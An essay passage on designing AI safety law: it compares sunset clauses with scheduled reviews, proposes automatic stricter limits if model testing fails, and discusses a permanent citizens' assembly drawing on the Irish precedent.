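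A sunset clause gives a law an end date unless legislators renew it. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired this way in 2004, after ten years, without anyone having to win a vote to repeal it. That is useful if the law was a mistake. But it also helps those who profit from delay. If an AI safety law needs renewal every five years and has an 80% chance each time, the chance that it survives five renewals is:

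0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Developers could defeat a law that has a sunset clause by spending heavily on lobbying in a single bad year. Sunset clauses make more sense for powers that a government might abuse, such as emergency control over AI companies or new forms of surveillance. The government should have to argue for those powers again to keep them.

With a scheduled review, the law stays in force while legislators reconsider it. This suits safety rules better, because deadlock doesn't remove the protection. The risk is that nobody acts on the review. Canada's finance ministers review the national pension plan every three years, and if the money is running short and they can't agree on a remedy, contributions rise automatically and pensions stop rising with prices. An AI law could similarly impose stricter temporary limits if an independent institute found that tests no longer caught dangerous models,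 and keep them in place until legislators agreed on new ones.

Neither method settles what people want from AI. To do that, John and MacAskill suggest a permanent citizens' assembly of 50 to 250 randomly chosen people, who would serve for about two years, hear from experts and advise on long-term issues. Members don't need to win elections or raise money, so they can consider slow problems such as job losses or the concentration of power. But the members are all people alive today, and whoever picks the experts can influence what the assembly concludes.

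Their advice also needs a route to a decision. Ireland's assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament called a referendum, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed to remove it. Without a similar route, an assembly on AI could spend two years on a careful report that ministers are free to ignore.
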